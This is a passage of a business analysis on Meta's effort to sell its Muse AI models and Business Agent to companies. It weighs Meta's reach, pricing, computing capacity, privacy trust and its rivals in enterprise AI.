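Reach is Meta's clearest advantage. Telecompaper reports that Meta has pointed to its existing dealings with "hundreds of millions" of businesses, and Veiga reports that 3.64 billion people use its apps each day. Meta can offer an agent inside an app that a shop owner already has open, which is much cheaper than sending a salesperson. MediaPost's *Meta Launches More Business-Facing Muse AI Offerings* (2026) also describes small and medium-sized businesses as the target.

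But small customers wouldn't add much revenue. If 1% of 200 million businesses paid $100 a month, Meta would take in $2.4 billion a year, a little under 1% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. Larger contracts would help, but Meta's reach matters less in winning them, because a company with 5,000 employees doesn't choose software based on who runs its Facebook Page. Workplace had Facebook's enormous audience behind it too. Carmi Levy, the technology analyst quoted by CIO, also expects small firms to be easier to sell to.

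Price matters more to companies that use a lot of tokens. A firm that sends 100 billion input tokens a month would pay $125,000 for Muse Spark on the Standard tier and $500,000 for GPT-5.5 at its May price, though rivals can cut their prices. For the 50-person retailer, token prices matter much less than how many chats the agent resolves.

Zuckerberg also sees Meta's computing capacity as an advantage, since the same chips can serve Muse, advertising and outside customers. If one business grows slowly, another can use the capacity. Yet the third-quarter accounts suggest Meta didn't have capacity to spare. 东方财富网 attributes higher infrastructure costs partly to cloud computing bought from other companies, and higher overall expenses partly to spending on other companies' AI tokens. Bell (2026), in *Meta is starting an enterprise business to justify its massive AI spending*, presents the new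 unit as a way to defend the investment. A customer with urgent work should ask for guaranteed capacity, since Meta's own products need the same chips.

Many objections to Meta concern trust, especially its record on privacy. Meta's best reply so far may be that many people evidently trust Muse with their finances. Zuckerberg told investors that Plaid, which links apps to bank accounts, had never seen a connector on another service generate as much traffic as Muse's. But these users are deciding only for themselves, while a company is also responsible for its customers' and employees' data, and it needs contracts and audit reports that Meta has yet to publish for most of these products.

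PYMNTS considers the gap between Meta and its competitors more institutional than technical, and argues that Meta has little to show for its earlier efforts to sell to corporations. Hiring Desai, who spent years at ServiceNow and MongoDB, is a direct response to this. Dina reports that MongoDB's shares fell by as much as 27% on the news, which suggests that investors thought highly of Desai, although any sudden departure can unsettle them. But one experienced executive can't supply the support staff, contracts and reference customers that a large buyer expects, and those will probably take years to build.

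Meta's rivals include Microsoft and Salesforce (Qureshi, 2026, *Meta Enterprise Platform Launches to Take On Microsoft, Salesforce*), whose software many large firms already use. The practice of embedding engineers with customers goes back to the data-analysis company Palantir, and most of Meta's competitors have adopted it. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI has set up a subsidiary for this work with more than $4 billion in initial investment, Salesforce has committed 1,000 engineers, and Google and Anthropic have similar plans.

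The API gives some support to Susan Li's view that the market isn't "locked down", since a firm can test Muse models without replacing its software. But a firm can leave just as easily, so Meta would have to keep winning on price or quality. Business Agent is harder to replace once a firm has built its customer service around it, and Meta's reach helps this product most.
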